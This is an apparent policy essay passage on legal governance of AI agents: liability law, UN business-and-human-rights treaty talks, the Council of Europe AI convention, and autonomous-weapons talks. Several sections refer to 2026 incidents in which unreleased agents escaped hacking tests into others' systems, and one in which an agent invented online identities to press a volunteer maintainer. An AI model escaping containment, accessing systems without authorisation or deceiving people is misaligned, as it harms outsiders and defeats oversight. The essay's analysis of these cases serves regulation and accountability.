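General rules have the advantage of already applying, without anyone first having to define an AI agent. The Partnership on AI's staff want the United Nations to appoint a special rapporteur on AI and human rights, an independent expert who would clarify how existing law covers agents. They accept that enforcement depends mostly on states and their domestic courts, so whether existing law suffices is largely a question of national liability law.

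Some scholars think existing liability law can handle harm caused by AI. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, finds that AI largely fits traditional liability rules, and rejects the common view that ordinary ideas of causation fail when models are opaque and unpredictable. Ramakrishnan, in an article for the Yale Journal on Regulation, gives a qualified defence of using negligence law, under which a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care, to govern the developers of general-purpose models. Legislators can also remove particular obstacles to liability. Srinivasan (2026) describes a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Under such a law, the company in state A could not use that defence.

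Others see serious gaps, which Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, considers especially large for model developers. The hospital case would be harder if the software company had rented its model from a developer in state C. The developer would say that its customer chose the task and the permissions, and the customer would reply that the model did something nobody had asked for. The hospital would need logs from both to find out who was careless. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that courts may have to divide responsibility among several firms, and that lawyers still dispute whether a company should pay for any harm its agent causes or only when it neglected reasonable precautions. Srinivasan wants policymakers to require technical means of tracing agents' actions before courts have to improvise.

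Governments have not settled these disputes. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, although experts doubt that American law covers rogue agents. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) also favours liability but argues that the law would have to change first. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) is an interview with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for trying again.

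The sceptics have the stronger argument where harm crosses borders. Negligence law may work well when the company, the victim and the evidence are all in one country with good courts. But the hospital has to rely on two or three legal systems, and the weakest may determine how much compensation it recovers.

A convention could fix much of this, without replacing the general rules, by defining due diligence for agents. For example, the parties could agree that reasonable care includes isolating risky tests, monitoring agents as they run, and stopping an agent within hours of a foreign government's warning. State B could then prove a breach just by showing that state A did not require these measures. The parties could also agree that a state without these requirements must prove that they would have made no difference, which would address the problem in the Serbian case.

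Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI in response to company leaders' warnings. International lawyers could draft a list of precautions before governments agree to negotiate. The list would not be binding, though, and the United States could reject it for the same reason it rejects the underlying duty.

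### The UN Guiding Principles

Attempts to impose human-rights duties directly on companies have gone badly. In 2003 a UN expert body approved draft norms that would have done so, but business groups and many governments objected, and the Commission on Human Rights declined to adopt them. The UN then asked John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, to find an approach governments would accept. In June 2011 the Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed his Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

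The principles restate the duty of states to protect people from abuses by companies, and call on companies to respect human rights and for remedies when they don't. A company should assess how its activities could harm people, act on what it finds, check whether its measures work, and report on them. To follow the principles, a developer of agents would test what an agent might do to outsiders as well as customers, restrict its permissions accordingly, monitor it in use, and help compensate anyone it harmed. International law does not require companies to do any of this.

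The principles have had most of their legal effect through national legislation. A 2017 French law requires the country's largest companies to publish and carry out plans to prevent abuses. The European Union adopted a directive on corporate due diligence in 2024, then cut it back before any company had to comply. NOVA BHRE's *A Binding Treaty on Business and Human Rights*, an academic review, treats this retreat as a new reason for a treaty. The retreat also gives reason to doubt that voluntary standards for agents will gradually become law.

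### The treaty talks since 2014

In June 2014 the Human Rights Council adopted a resolution by Ecuador and South Africa to start negotiating a binding treaty on transnational corporations and human rights. The vote was 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions. China, India and Russia voted in favour. The United States, Japan, Britain, France and Germany, where many of the world's largest companies are based, voted against.

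The treaty's scope was disputed from the start. A footnote to the resolution excluded local businesses, but the EU wanted the treaty to cover every company. EU delegates left the first session in 2015. For AI agents, the EU's broader scope is right because a small domestic firm can damage a foreign hospital without having any office or supplier abroad. The 2023 draft covers all business activities, but the EU still did not fully join the talks. France's national human-rights commission was still urging France to help secure a negotiating mandate for the EU (CNCDH, 2023).

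At the October 2025 session, the EU commented on nearly every provision under discussion but again had no mandate, according to CIDSE's *11th Session of the Open-ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025). CIDSE, an alliance of Catholic development organisations, counted 63 participating states. The United States stayed away until 2021, when it joined to propose a looser framework. In 2025 it stopped taking part in the Human Rights Council's work.

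Several clauses under negotiation would help the hospital in state B. One would make parent companies jointly liable for abuses across their supply chains, so that a victim could recover the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. Another would let a court hear a case when the victim has no other court to go to. CIDSE reported wide support for the liability clause and an emerging consensus on the court clause. Campaigners also wanted longer time limits for claims and a right for victims to rely on whichever country's law favours them most.

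Other disputes have little to do with liability. Gulf states repeatedly opposed any mention of sexual orientation and gender identity. Delegations also argued about references to the environment, whether human rights should prevail over trade agreements, and a provision meant to limit corporate influence. As the session ended, critics complained of a "complete lack of engagement" with business and called for a rethink of the whole process, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Day 5 Friday 24 October*.

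ESCR-Net's *UN treaty on business and human rights* (2026) reports that the chair, Marcelo Vázquez Bermúdez of Ecuador, then announced that he intended to finish the treaty within two years. In May 2026, delegates from more than 35 states discussed the preamble and the first article. A campaigner from FIAN International, which works on the right to food, told ESCR-Net that Saudi Arabia, Japan, Britain and Russia had been "defensive". Russia had voted for the talks in 2014, so a state's vote to begin negotiating is weak evidence of what it will later accept.

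The twelfth session ran from 12 to 16 October 2026. As the session closed, Friends of the Earth Europe's *UN Treaty* announced that a strong treaty was "on the horizon". The chair plans another draft for 2027, and CIDSE (2026) wants negotiators to put substance before speed. After the previous session, the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation's *UN Treaty* called it uncertain whether states would agree on a treaty in the near future. That assessment still seems safer than Friends of the Earth Europe's, more than twelve years after the vote.

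The treaty has been delayed partly because it would cover every human right and every industry. A convention on agents could be much shorter and avoid most of the side disputes. It would still face the division behind the 2014 vote, between states that are home to the companies and states whose people bear the harm. China could support a treaty on multinationals with little risk to its own companies when most multinationals were Western, but it now has AI developers of its own to protect.

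Governments have moved faster on liability for a single industry. In March 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall, and by November 1969 states had adopted a convention on oil pollution. It makes a tanker's owner liable without proof of negligence, usually up to a limit, and requires large tankers to carry insurance. Victims sue in the country where the damage happened, and other member states must enforce the judgment. The same terms would solve most of the hospital's problems, but they would be harder to enforce. A coastal state can turn away an uninsured tanker at its port, while no country has a comparable checkpoint for agents, which can reach a hospital through any network connection. The United States never joined the oil convention either, and relies on its own law.

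## The Council of Europe's convention on artificial intelligence

States have already agreed on one binding treaty about AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It was drafted by the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. A framework convention sets general duties and institutions and leaves the details to later agreements or national law. The convention has no rules specifically for AI agents, and in late November 2026 it was still not in force. It does show how much a large group of governments, including the United States, was prepared to sign about AI in general.

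### How governments negotiated it

In 2019, the Council of Europe set up a committee to study whether a treaty on artificial intelligence was feasible. A second committee took over in 2022 and wrote the text. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the member governments asked the committee for "general common principles" and a text "conducive to innovation", instructions that already pointed towards a mild treaty. They adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September (Council of Europe, 2024).

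The European Union joined the talks, as did eleven states from outside the Council of Europe: the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Israel, the Holy See, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Uruguay and Argentina. China and India did not take part, nor did Russia, which the Council had expelled in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. The talks therefore included the home governments of most leading Western AI developers but not the government of their Chinese competitors.

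Accounts differ on how open the process was. The Council of Europe counts 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry as "actively involved". CAIDP, a campaign group, complains in its record of the talks, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), that civil society was denied active participation in the drafting. Both accounts can be accurate, because observers attended the main sessions while governments, at the request of the United States, worked on the wording among themselves.

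The main concession to the United States concerned private companies. The United States and several of its allies wanted the treaty to bind public authorities and leave the treatment of companies to each state, whereas the EU wanted the same rules for both. The final treaty lets each state choose whether to apply the same rules to companies. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, likewise traces the treaty's treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated it. The compromise came late, and governments had still not committed themselves to any of the draft's provisions when the Council of Europe (2023) published the text from the second of three readings that December.

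Negotiators also weakened a smaller promise. An early Council of Europe draft referred to "further binding or non-binding instruments" for particular sectors, but the final preamble mentions only "further instruments", without specifying binding ones.

The United States signed the convention on the day it opened for signature but has not ratified it, and the Trump administration is unlikely to do so. European governments therefore accepted a looser treaty to accommodate a country that may never join, as negotiators have done in other fields. The looser terms may still help bring in Canada and Japan, which signed in February 2025 but have not ratified either.

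### What the text requires

Article 2 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, "that may influence physical or virtual environments". The drafters took this definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development so that different laws would use the same terms. It clearly covers agents. Under the definition, systems vary in their autonomy, but none of the treaty's duties depends on how autonomous a system is. The treaty therefore doesn't have to settle where agency begins, but it ends up applying the same general rules to a spam filter and an agent with a bank password.

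Article 3 requires each party to apply the convention to its own public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It must declare whether it will do this by applying the convention's principles and obligations to those companies directly or by taking "other appropriate measures".

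Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, reproduces three of the declarations made so far on this choice. Norway will apply the obligations to companies, and the EU will do the same through its AI Act. Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures without specifying any. Under the drafters' explanatory report, such measures may be voluntary, so a government could argue that its companies' pledges are enough to comply. A state can also change its declaration at any time.

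Most of the duties are principles. Parties must have measures to protect human dignity, equality and privacy, to ensure adequate transparency and oversight, and to hold someone accountable when AI harms human rights, democracy or the rule of law. When an AI system has violated people's rights, parties must give them a way to complain and an effective remedy. The treaty usually requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing law may be enough. According to the explanatory report, the treaty is not intended to create new human-rights obligations.

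Article 16, on risk management, comes closest to requiring guardrails. Parties must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems, taking account of the severity and likelihood of harm. The measures must include monitoring and documentation throughout a system's life and, "where appropriate", testing before first use and after significant changes. A government could build good rules for agents on this basis, including isolated test environments and live monitors, but it could also do much less and still claim that its measures matched the risk.

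The last paragraph of article 16 requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or another measure on any use of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each government decides for itself whether a use is incompatible and whether to act, and it can comply by considering a ban and rejecting it. The Council of Europe's summary therefore overstates the provision by labelling it "red lines". Unlike the Convention against Torture, the AI convention prohibits nothing outright.

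### Security and defence

Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, whether a government agency or a company carries them out. Those activities must still respect other international law and democratic institutions. The convention still covers ordinary policing and the civilian uses of systems that also have security uses. But each government will make the first judgement about what its security requires, and the convention gives nobody the power to overrule that judgement.

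The convention excludes national defence altogether. The drafters copied the wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949, which keeps defence out of the organisation's remit, so the exclusion was less of a concession than it looks. A treaty covering military agents would need to come from another organisation. The security exclusion is a bigger problem for a convention on agents, because it would exempt intelligence services' use of hacking agents.

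The treaty allows fewer formal opt-outs than the torture convention. Only federal states may make a reservation, which lets them limit their obligations where their constitutions leave a matter to their constituent states. Governments have little need of reservations because most of the flexibility is already in the text. Withdrawal is also easy, taking effect a little over three months after a party gives notice, compared with a year for the torture convention.

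### Signatures and ratifications

The EU and nine states signed the convention on the first day: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom and the United States. Eleven more states had signed by the middle of 2026. The latest was Albania on 15 June, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). No EU member state has signed separately, because the EU acts for all 27. Six of the eleven states outside the Council of Europe that helped negotiate the treaty, including Australia and Mexico, have not signed it.

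Only two of the 21 signatories have ratified the convention. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026, and its treaty office's list for October records Bosnia and Herzegovina's ratification on the 28th. The November list, as of the 26th, shows no further signatures or ratifications.

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but is not a member state. Three more ratifications are needed, including two from member states. The convention would then enter into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. Even if three governments ratified before the end of December 2026, it would not bind anyone until 1 April 2027.

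Five ratifications is a very low threshold, a quarter of what the torture convention needed, yet after more than two years the treaty still hasn't reached it. Slow parliaments may explain the delay more than opposition does. The European Parliament approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU could ratify easily, though, because it already had the AI Act, which the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) describes as the first comprehensive regulation of AI. Hathaway's work on torture raised the problem that the governments readiest to accept an obligation may be those with the least to change, and the EU fits that pattern well.

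### An agent that leaves its test environment

Suppose the convention were in force for every country concerned, and an unreleased agent broke out of a hacking test and entered other people's systems, as happened in the incidents disclosed from July 2026 onwards. The developer would first argue that the treaty does not apply, because Article 3 excludes research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use". But the exclusion does not cover testing carried out in a way that has the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

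The exception probably covers the breakout. It requires only a potential for interference, so nobody has to show that the developer meant to harm anyone or that harm occurred. The developer's belief that the test was sealed would be a poor defence, because the wording concerns how the test was actually run, and an agent with hacking tools and a route to the internet has the potential to reach real people's data. On a natural reading, the exclusion would also be unavailable if the agent was built on a product already on sale. Well-isolated tests that fail unforeseeably are harder cases, because a government that wanted to protect its developers could argue that those tests had no potential for interference when they began.

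A second difficulty is that the interference must concern human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Corrupting hospital records or copying a database of personal details would qualify, but stealing test answers from a company's server or cluttering a neglected wiki with messages may not. The treaty covers such wrongs against property or computer security only indirectly, if at all, which is a further reason for a convention on agents to prohibit unauthorised access in itself.

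If the treaty does apply, its duties on accountability, oversight and risk management would oblige the government to adopt measures that require some monitoring of such tests and make somebody answerable for the damage. The remedies article fits less well. It calls for enough information to contest a system's decision, so its drafters evidently had in mind a person whom an algorithm has refused a loan or a visa. A hospital whose records an agent has corrupted has no decision to contest. It needs logs and compensation, and it may first need someone to tell it that an agent was responsible.

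Another provision requires parties to seek to ensure, "as appropriate for the context", that people know when they are dealing with an AI system rather than a human. This would have applied quite directly to Britain's AISI, one of whose agents invented online identities to press a volunteer software maintainer. Because AISI is a public authority, Britain could not have used the looser option for companies. It might have invoked national security, since AISI studies AI's security risks, but accidentally deceiving a volunteer seems unlikely to serve that purpose.

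Even when the research exclusion applies, parties must still, as appropriate, exchange useful information about AI's significant effects on human rights, including risks that "have arisen in research contexts". After a serious breakout, the developer's government should therefore warn the other parties. Such a warning could be valuable, but it depends on the government knowing about the incident, and the treaty does not require companies to report it.

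Enforcement would fall mostly to national authorities. Each party must have at least one independent body with the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance. This obligation could help a regulator that is short of money or legal authority. But the body oversees the convention's duties as its own government has implemented them, so it may have little to enforce if that government relies on voluntary pledges.

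The treaty sets up a Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives. Each party must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can hold public hearings, recommend how to interpret the treaty, and help governments settle disputes amicably. It cannot fine a state or inspect a laboratory, and it does not hear individual complaints. Independent experts sit on the UN's treaty bodies, but here governments would review one another, which would give them an obvious reason to be lenient.

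The state whose hospital was damaged could raise the matter there or negotiate directly with the developer's government. Its argument would be slightly stronger than under the general rules on due diligence, because a government that had done nothing about private developers would clearly be in breach. It would be much harder to prove a breach if the government had taken some action, but not enough.

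Victims in Europe might have more success at the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints from individuals against the Council of Europe's member states. The court enforces the older European Convention on Human Rights and has often interpreted it in light of other Council of Europe treaties. It could use the AI convention to decide what precautions a government should have required from developers on its territory. That would give the AI convention some force in countries such as Britain and Norway. It would not constrain a developer answerable only to the United States, which is outside the court's jurisdiction.

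### What the European Commission can do to a developer

The EU AI Act is a law that applies directly to companies, adopted by a union whose members have already given it power to legislate for them. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which most agents run on. It can demand documents from a provider and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access for an evaluation.

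None of this needs the consent of the developer's home government. The Commission can act against an American company because that company wants European customers, and the convention gives its parties no comparable leverage. The parties to a treaty on agents could strengthen it by agreeing to keep a developer's products off all their markets until the developer met the common rules. This would matter to a company even if its own government did not join.

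The AI Act also has a research exclusion, and its wording is arguably worse for accidents than the convention's. It excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, unless the testing is in "real-world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A hacking test that was supposed to stay inside a simulation does not obviously qualify, even after the agent has reached somebody's live network. The Commission responds that providers of the most powerful models must also manage risks arising from development, but it is uncertain whether that is enough for an unreleased prototype. The matter would be easier to settle under the convention's test, which is whether the activity had the potential to interfere with rights.

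The convention's exception is better drafted than the AI Act's, but nobody can enforce the convention. Parties could copy the exception's wording into national laws backed by inspectors and penalties, and the EU could add it to the AI Act in a future amendment.

### Whether later agreements could fill the gaps

Critics raised most of these weaknesses at the time. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights* reported complaints about loopholes and the absence of enforcement mechanisms. The European Data Protection Supervisor, whose representatives sat in the EU's delegation, had warned in March 2024 that the provisions were so general and largely declarative that states would apply them differently. These criticisms are right, because under the current text a government that already has ordinary privacy and equality laws could join and change very little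 about how companies test or run agents.

The defence is that a framework convention is supposed to start this way. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), a law-journal article, quotes a UN Economic Commission for Europe definition under which such treaties make broad commitments and leave the details to national law or other instruments. States that cannot yet agree on details can still agree to keep meeting. They can later add protocols, separate treaties that supplement a convention and bind only the states that join them.

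In a 2024 book chapter, *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas concluded that a framework convention may be the most workable form for global AI governance, although an imperfect one. They recommended a hybrid with a wide scope that would also contain, from the start, specific obligations and means of implementing them on issues where states already agree. The Council of Europe's treaty has a wide scope but few specific obligations, and even its general obligations are optional in form for private companies.

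The ozone treaties provide the best case for starting with a weak framework. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 required states to do little more than cooperate on research and take "appropriate measures". In September 1987, a year before that convention entered into force, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which set dates for cutting production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals. The AI convention's slow ratification therefore need not prevent a stronger protocol. The same approach met more difficulty with climate change. Governments adopted a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which set binding targets only for richer countries. The protocol took until 2005 to enter into force, the United States never ratified it, and Canada later withdrew.

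Several things helped in the ozone case. A small number of companies made the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits as substitutes became realistic. Scientists reported the hole over Antarctica two months after governments adopted the framework. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that didn't join, which removed much of the advantage of staying out. Cutting carbon emissions, by contrast, meant changing nearly every industry, and Kyoto had no similar penalty for countries that stayed out.

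AI agents share features with both the ozone and climate problems. A few companies build the most capable models, and the incidents of 2026 revealed an alarming danger. Some dangerous practices also have cheap substitutes. For example, a developer can run the same hacking test with better isolation and a monitor. A protocol on containing tests and reporting incidents would therefore have a fair chance of resembling the ozone agreement. A protocol limiting the capabilities of new models would be closer to Kyoto, because each country would have to give up a lot, and how much would depend on what its rivals did.

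The Council of Europe has a closer precedent. It opened a convention on human rights and biomedicine for signature in April 1997, shortly after scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Just over nine months later it opened a protocol prohibiting the cloning of human beings, which entered into force in 2001. Governments can evidently move very quickly from general principles to a specific prohibition when an event gets their attention. It helped that nobody could yet clone a human being and no industry depended on human cloning. A protocol against deliberately releasing an AI agent that nobody can stop would have the same advantage, provided states adopted it before anyone found such agents useful.

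The cloning protocol also shows the limits of this route. A state can ratify it only after ratifying the biomedicine convention, and Britain and Germany, two of Europe's main centres of biological research, have joined neither treaty. If a protocol on agents followed the same rule, the United States would first have to ratify a convention that it has left unratified since 2024. China would first need an invitation to join the convention, because it took no part in the negotiations. It could be invited only once the convention was in force, and only if every existing party agreed.

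## The talks on autonomous weapons and the ban on landmines

The Council of Europe's convention does not cover national defence. Governments instead discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 framework treaty deals with weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike, and its 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China and India. After thirteen years of talks, they have agreed on a description of an autonomous weapon, but not on whether to write a treaty. A similar deadlock over landmines ended in the 1990s when a group of governments negotiated a ban outside the CCW, without the largest military powers.

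### From informal talks to a two-year mandate

The CCW's parties decided in November 2013 to hold informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they created a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, open to every party, and have reconvened it every year since. In 2023 they asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so the experts had to draft the contents of an agreement before anyone had decided whether it would bind states.

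The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a running draft. After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, delegates described what the group had given up to reach consensus. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil, Ireland and Norway regretted the removal of language on making the weapons reliable and predictable and their use traceable. The group had also dropped a provision on repeating legal reviews after a weapon is modified. The United States said the group had needed more time to agree on that subject.

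The CCW's review conference in November then had to decide what to do with the report. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes a proposal by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama for 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending in a draft protocol. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chairs the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

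The conference adopted neither plan. On 21 November it gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended this as a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty. The experts must now write an instrument instead of listing its elements, but this is modest progress because the parties have again postponed the question that divides them most. They will decide only after the drafting whether the result is a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

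### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Harpy, a drone Israel has sold since the 1990s, is a good test of the competing definitions. An operator chooses an area and launches the drone, which circles there until it detects an enemy air-defence radar, then dives into the radar without anyone approving that particular target. The Harpy is designed to destroy equipment, but it can easily kill the radar's crew.

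The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy covers any weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes the Harpy. China proposed a much narrower definition in 2018, under which a weapon also had to be impossible to stop once started and able to learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. The Harpy falls well outside that definition, as would nearly any weapon an army might want to buy. China could therefore support a ban on fully autonomous weapons, as it did that year, with almost no loss of military capability.

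The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft from the end of that year, described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can find and attack a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. The Harpy would fit this description because the draft expressly included weapons whose operators set the target's parameters in advance.

The version that states agreed in September 2026 refers to weapons and components "operating together" that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without their operator's intervention. In a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said that a weapon's capability determines whether it is covered, and that the group had not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. An army therefore can't exempt the Harpy by calling it an anti-equipment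 weapon.

Under his explanation, a weapon counts as autonomous if the attackers choose only a category of target, such as any radar in a certain valley, and the weapon picks the individual target. It apparently may not count if they choose a particular formation they have identified themselves. The same Harpy could then be inside or outside the definition depending on its orders, which is hard to reconcile with a definition based on what a weapon can do.

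The definition is even harder to apply to networks. Suppose a separate scout drone detects the radar and passes its position to the Harpy. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out that the older phrase, "functionally integrated", covered only components that a weapon needs to work. It excluded a military weather station that helps a missile battery, for example, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new wording, the scout could count as part of the weapon merely because it can contribute to an attack, and governments might have to put it through the legal review that the law of war requires for new weapons. In den Bosch maintained that the change made no real difference. Sari's reading is more natural, and governments will probably have this argument again once they negotiate.

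### What human control requires

Nearly every government at the Geneva talks accepts that people must control these weapons, partly because governments mean different things by "control". The US directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander who understands the Harpy could meet that requirement before launch. The ICRC wants "meaningful human control", by which it means limits on where, for how long and against what a weapon operates, and a person who can intervene. Russia also calls human control important but would let each state decide its forms and methods. A treaty on Russia's terms would add almost nothing, since each government would judge its own practice.

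Under the 2025 draft, states were to limit the types of target, the length and area of the operation, and the number of attacks a weapon could make by itself. They were also to prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, and to make sure it could be deactivated or would disable itself. A Harpy confined to a small area for an hour, with a working self-destruct mechanism, would probably comply, but one allowed to fly over a populated region until it ran out of fuel probably wouldn't.

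The final report requires "control and human judgment", which people may exercise directly or indirectly, a point Italy welcomed. Norway complained that the report kept only some of the measures needed to maintain control and dropped a rule on human authorisation for major changes to a weapon's mission and targets. Turkey stated for the record that the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control of a weapon. On Turkey's reading, an army could keep using the Harpy much as before. The ICRC judged that the report mostly restated general principles and lacked the operational guidance that developers and soldiers need.

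### Prohibiting some weapons and restricting the rest

Most governments that want a treaty favour a two-part structure, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the others. The ICRC (2026) proposed in August that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and allow the rest to target only objects that are military by nature, such as radars and tanks. They could not target a bridge, which becomes a military target only because of how an army uses it. The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable.

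The Harpy could remain lawful under these criteria, subject to limits on its use. An army that altered it to home in on soldiers' phones would break the rule. The distinction is imperfect, because people operate radars and sit in tanks, but an engineer or a military lawyer could usually apply it. It also lets armies keep their missile defenses, which they would be least willing to give up.

The prohibitions in the 2025 draft were much weaker. One covered weapons that the law of war already forbids, such as inherently indiscriminate ones. The other covered the use of autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. According to Brazil, the final report dropped even the second prohibition, although Brazil regards it as part of existing law. The report keeps the division between prohibitions and regulations, as France said, but it omits the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that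 target people. Without new bans of that kind, the division changes little.

### One objection is enough

The United States praised the September report, then argued for a multi-year mandate with more technical work and voluntary exchanges of national practice. By November it openly favoured voluntary norms over a treaty. Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions and thinks autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. China supports further rules within the CCW and a mandate that everyone can accept, but has not publicly committed to a treaty.

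European governments are divided, though less sharply. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Norway wanted treaty negotiations to start at once. Switzerland also wants a binding treaty but would combine it with political commitments. France was willing to negotiate but would settle for less if that kept everyone in the talks. Germany called for work on a "meaningful instrument", and Britain for a mandate with broad support. Peru, whose ambassador had to find the compromise, thought the time had come to turn areas of agreement into specific rules and offered to help find a mandate that was ambitious but balanced.

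These differences seem minor compared with the broad support for action in the General Assembly. On 29 October 2026, in its disarmament committee, 163 states voted for a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and nine states abstained. The United States had voted for the Assembly's first resolution on the subject, which passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions.

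An "instrument" need not be binding, so the vote overstates support for a treaty. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. During the November conference, it counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That is still a large majority of the CCW's membership, but their support did not change the outcome.

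The CCW's parties have long taken decisions by consensus, so a proposal fails if any party formally objects. Four of the five states that voted no in October belong to the CCW, and any one of them could have stopped a treaty mandate alone. Turkey, which insists that the experts' work must not become a step towards a binding treaty, could have done the same. An objector also doesn't need to persuade anyone, and can wait while supporters of a treaty weaken their own text in the hope of keeping the objector in the talks. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes states preventing debate by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure or by blocking observers from taking part.

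Consensus has sometimes worked. In 1995 the CCW's parties agreed to a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army depended on them. But they have not adopted a new protocol since 2003, when they agreed to one on unexploded munitions left behind after wars. Consensus can evidently produce a ban when no powerful state wants the weapon, but several powerful states want autonomous weapons.

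In den Bosch told Reuters in March that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the talks failed. Singapore's delegate made the main argument against this, saying a treaty would hardly be effective without the states most capable of building autonomous weapons. South Africa, India and South Korea also warned against splitting the talks between forums. The Mine Ban Treaty provides nearly three decades of evidence on whether Singapore is right.

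### The treaty that left the forum

The landmine dispute also began in the CCW. In May 1996 its parties revised their protocol on mines but could agree only on restrictions, such as requiring mines to be detectable and some of them to self-destruct. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban.

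The negotiators met in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that let them adopt the text by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for changes, including an exception for the Korean peninsula. If the rules had required consensus, it could have held up the treaty until it got them. Instead, it failed to win enough support and withdrew its proposals, and the other governments adopted the ban. In December, 122 states signed the treaty, which entered into force on 1 March 1999, less than two and a half years after Axworthy's invitation.

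The treaty forbids its parties to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, and allows no reservations. Parties have four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten years to clear mined land, though they can ask for more time to clear it. The CCW's protocol had defined these mines as ones "primarily designed" to explode when a person comes near or touches them. The drafters in Oslo removed "primarily" so that an army could not keep a mine by claiming it had some other main purpose. They left out anti-vehicle mines, including those with devices that explode when someone tries to move the mine, which made the ban easier for many armies to accept.

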